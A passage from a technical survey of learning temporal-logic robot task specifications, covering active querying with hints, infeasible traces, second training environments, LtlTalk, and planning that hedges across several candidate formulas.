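A label can mark a run as wrong, but it doesn't give the reason. Roy and Huang's learner can therefore ask the teacher general questions, such as whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order. It can then ask which events the teacher means. The learner can use the answers for ranking, where it compares formulas that match the answers earlier, or for pruning, where it searches other formulas only if no matching formula fits the labels.

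When the general hints were correct, pruning reduced the average number of labels per run from 16.2 to 14.6 on free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments. Ranking barely changed these averages, but it raised the three-rival rule's success in environments from 40 to 64 of 80 runs. The simulated teacher could give detailed hints for 25 of the targets. These hints saved about as many labels as the general ones did. In environments the average fell from 13.7 labels to 11.9, and on free traces it fell from 16.0 to 14.1.

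The exhaustive learner still identified every target when it used incorrect hints for ranking. When it used them for pruning, it succeeded in only 74 of 100 free runs and 43 of 80 environment runs with general hints, and in 58 of 100 free runs with detailed hints. A wrong hint sends the search to the wrong set of formulas, and if any formula there fits the labels, the learner searches no further. Saving about two questions does not seem worth this risk unless the user is very sure of the hint.

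A program gave all these answers. Roy and Huang leave human users, noisy labels and the translation of English into formulas to future work. The learner removes every formula that contradicts a label, so one wrong label can permanently eliminate the intended formula.

### Asking about impossible traces

In Taxi, no feasible trace separates F g from F(p ∧ F g), so the learner drops the pick-up without issuing a query. Only the restriction to feasible traces prevents it from identifying the pick-up condition. On free traces, the exhaustive learner identified F(a ∧ F b), which is the same formula with different letters, in every run.

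The same effect appeared outside the taxi example, in a classification test by Camacho and McIlraith. An agent completed and shipped five orders in one of four fixed sequences, and their learner mostly returned formulas of size 3 that did not describe the sequence. One formula meant that order 5 stays unshipped until four stacks are available, and it classified the test examples perfectly. Camacho and McIlraith attribute this to the constraints that all the examples shared. Under other constraints, the availability of stacks might not indicate the sequence.

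A detailed hint may not lead Roy and Huang's learner to reject F g, even when the hint states the missing condition. The hint "the taxi must pick someone up" translates into F p, which rejects {g}, while F g accepts it. But the learner checks candidates against hints on a pool of short traces, and in an environment this pool contains only feasible ones. On those traces, F g rejects everything that F p rejects, so it passes the check. Checking hints against all traces would remove F g.

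The learner could also ask about {g} directly, as a hypothetical, but it's unclear how the user should answer. In Taxi, {g} describes the delivery of a passenger who never got in. A user might reasonably reply that this can't happen, which doesn't give the learner a label. The user could answer if someone described a situation in which it could happen, such as one where a dispatch system records an arrival whenever the taxi reaches the address.

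Many other hypothetical traces would concern situations that no robot will ever encounter, and the user would have to answer a question about each one. A language model could answer some of these questions, as Mixtral did for Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, but then the result depends on the model's prediction of what the user wants.

### A second training environment

Describing such a situation amounts to specifying a second environment. If the learner can ask about feasible traces from two environments, E₁ and E₂, it can't distinguish φ from ψ only when

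(L(E₁) ∪ L(E₂)) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

Adding a second environment, E₂, can distinguish formulas that were equivalent in E₁, but it can't make distinguishable formulas equivalent. Let E₁ be Taxi and let E₂ be a town where g is true whenever the taxi is at the destination, with or without a passenger. The run {};{};{g} is feasible in E₂, and it satisfies F g but not F(p ∧ F g). If the teacher rejects the run, F g is ruled out. If the teacher accepts it, F(p ∧ F g) is ruled out, and the pick-up was not part of the task.

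The learner can also ask whether, in a town without a river, it is acceptable to reach the goal without crossing a bridge. The teacher says yes, which rules out F(b ∧ F g). With the answers to both questions, the learner can keep the pick-up requirement and drop the bridge requirement, which it could not do by preferring short formulas or by preferring strict ones.

Demonstrations from a second environment help even when the learner asks no questions, but they help a strict learner more. If a driver reaches the goal in a town without a river, the formula that requires a bridge must be wrong. If that driver also carries a passenger in every run, the strict learner drops the accidental bridge condition but keeps the required pick-up. A smallest-formula learner gains nothing from these runs, because F g accepts all of them.

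Choosing the second environment is harder than using it. It has to permit a violation of the missing condition, and nobody knows yet what that condition is. The disagreement between two candidate formulas can guide the choice. Gavran and colleagues do this in LtlTalk, where the solver looks for a new starting layout as well as a run. In their example, the user asks the robot to take one red item from tile (7,4), and four candidates fit the demonstration:

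- take one red item
- take one item of any colour
- take every red item
- cross a wet tile before taking every red item

The tool first draws a layout with only a green triangle on that tile and shows the robot taking it. The user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". The tool then shows a layout with two red items, in which the robot stays dry and takes one of them. The user accepts this, which leaves only the intended formula. The solver also minimises the length of the run and the complexity of the layout so that each picture is easy to judge.

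LtlTalk changes the layout of its world but not the laws. The robot can never enter a wall, for example, so no layout the tool could draw would test a rule against entering walls. To test conditions like this, someone has to relax the laws. In DoorKey, they could remove the lock. The agent could then open the door before getting the key, and this run, {};{o};{o,k}, satisfies F k but violates ¬o U k.

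Roy and Huang's search could run on such a modified copy without much change, since it needs only a list of states and transitions. The learner would have to keep the rival formulas that it now discards as equivalent. Before a robot moved to a new town, the program could compare its formula with the stored rivals in a model of that town and ask a question wherever they disagreed. This would require no new demonstrations. Free traces are the extreme case, in which the environment has no restrictions. Removing only the restrictions that might fail in practice leads to fewer questions and makes them easier to answer.

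### Acting on several formulas at once

When nobody is available to answer questions, a robot can keep several formulas and look for a run that does reasonably well under all of them. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, represent a task as a list of formulas, each with a probability. Each formula adds to a run's score if the run satisfies it and subtracts the same amount if the run violates it.

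In one of their examples, two formulas both require the robot to avoid one place and reach another. The less likely formula, with probability 0.3, also requires it to visit a third place first. Going straight to the destination satisfies only the more likely formula, so its probability-weighted score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Visiting the third place first satisfies both formulas and scores 1, so the robot makes the extra visit even though it is probably unnecessary. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) has a table-setting example with the same probabilities, in which the robot should place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

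Shah and colleagues define four ways to choose a run. The table applies them to the taxi, using the eight-to-one odds from the simplicity prior, which give F g a probability of 8/9 and F(p ∧ F g) a probability of 1/9.

| Criterion | What the planner tries to satisfy | Result for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| most likely | the single most probable formula | may arrive empty |
| maximum coverage | as many formulas as possible | fetches the passenger |
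| minimum regret | all formulas, weighted by probability | fetches the passenger, scoring 1 instead of 7/9 |
| chance constrained | the most probable formulas, until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ | may arrive empty if δ = 0.2; fetches the passenger if δ = 0.1 |

If a learner reports only its best formula, the planner can use only the first criterion. Under minimum regret, the taxi carries the passenger even if the stricter formula has only a small probability, because a run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one. This holds only if the planner ignores the length of the run. If it also subtracted 0.05 points per step, the five extra steps would lose 0.25 points, more than the 0.22 gained by satisfying both formulas, and the taxi would again arrive empty.

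Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on the dinner-table task, using the formulas that the Bayesian learner had inferred from 30 demonstrations. There were 25 of them, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable. The most probable one lacked an ordering rule that the true formula contained. They ran each planner 20,000 times in simulation:

| Criterion | Formulas used | States needed to track them | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders used |
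|---|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The planner that used only the most probable formula broke a rule in about half the runs, as expected if the order of two pieces is left to chance. On a real robot arm, it did so in 8 of 20 runs, while the other planners made no mistakes. Adding two more formulas removed nearly all the errors in simulation. None of the three formulas was the true one, so at least one of the two added formulas must have contained the missing rule. It seems that a learner doesn't have to keep the true formula, as long as the formulas it keeps together cover the missing condition.

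The last column shows a drawback of the minimum-regret planner, which used only 1,962 of the 6,720 valid orders for placing the eight pieces. (The 10,215 orders in the first row include invalid ones.) Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between creativity and risk. A robot that tries to satisfy 25 formulas also follows rules that nobody intended, and it has to track about 16 times as many states as a robot with one formula.

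In the taxi example, the unintended rule is to cross a bridge. If F(b ∧ F g) is on the list with any nonzero probability, minimum regret sends the taxi over a bridge whenever there is one, however long the detour. This does less damage than a single strict formula would, because in a town without a river the taxi can still earn the score for F g by driving to the goal. A penalty per step would prevent long detours, but it would also make the taxi leave behind passengers who are far from the route, unless the pick-up had a higher probability than the bridge.

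Some candidate formulas also conflict, so no run can satisfy them all. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, incompatible with both, has a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, while minimum regret satisfies the third. The two siren rules, "pull over" and "never pull over", also conflict once a siren sounds. If the demonstrations contained no siren and the prior gives both rules the same probability, both criteria produce a tie, and the robot has to ask someone.
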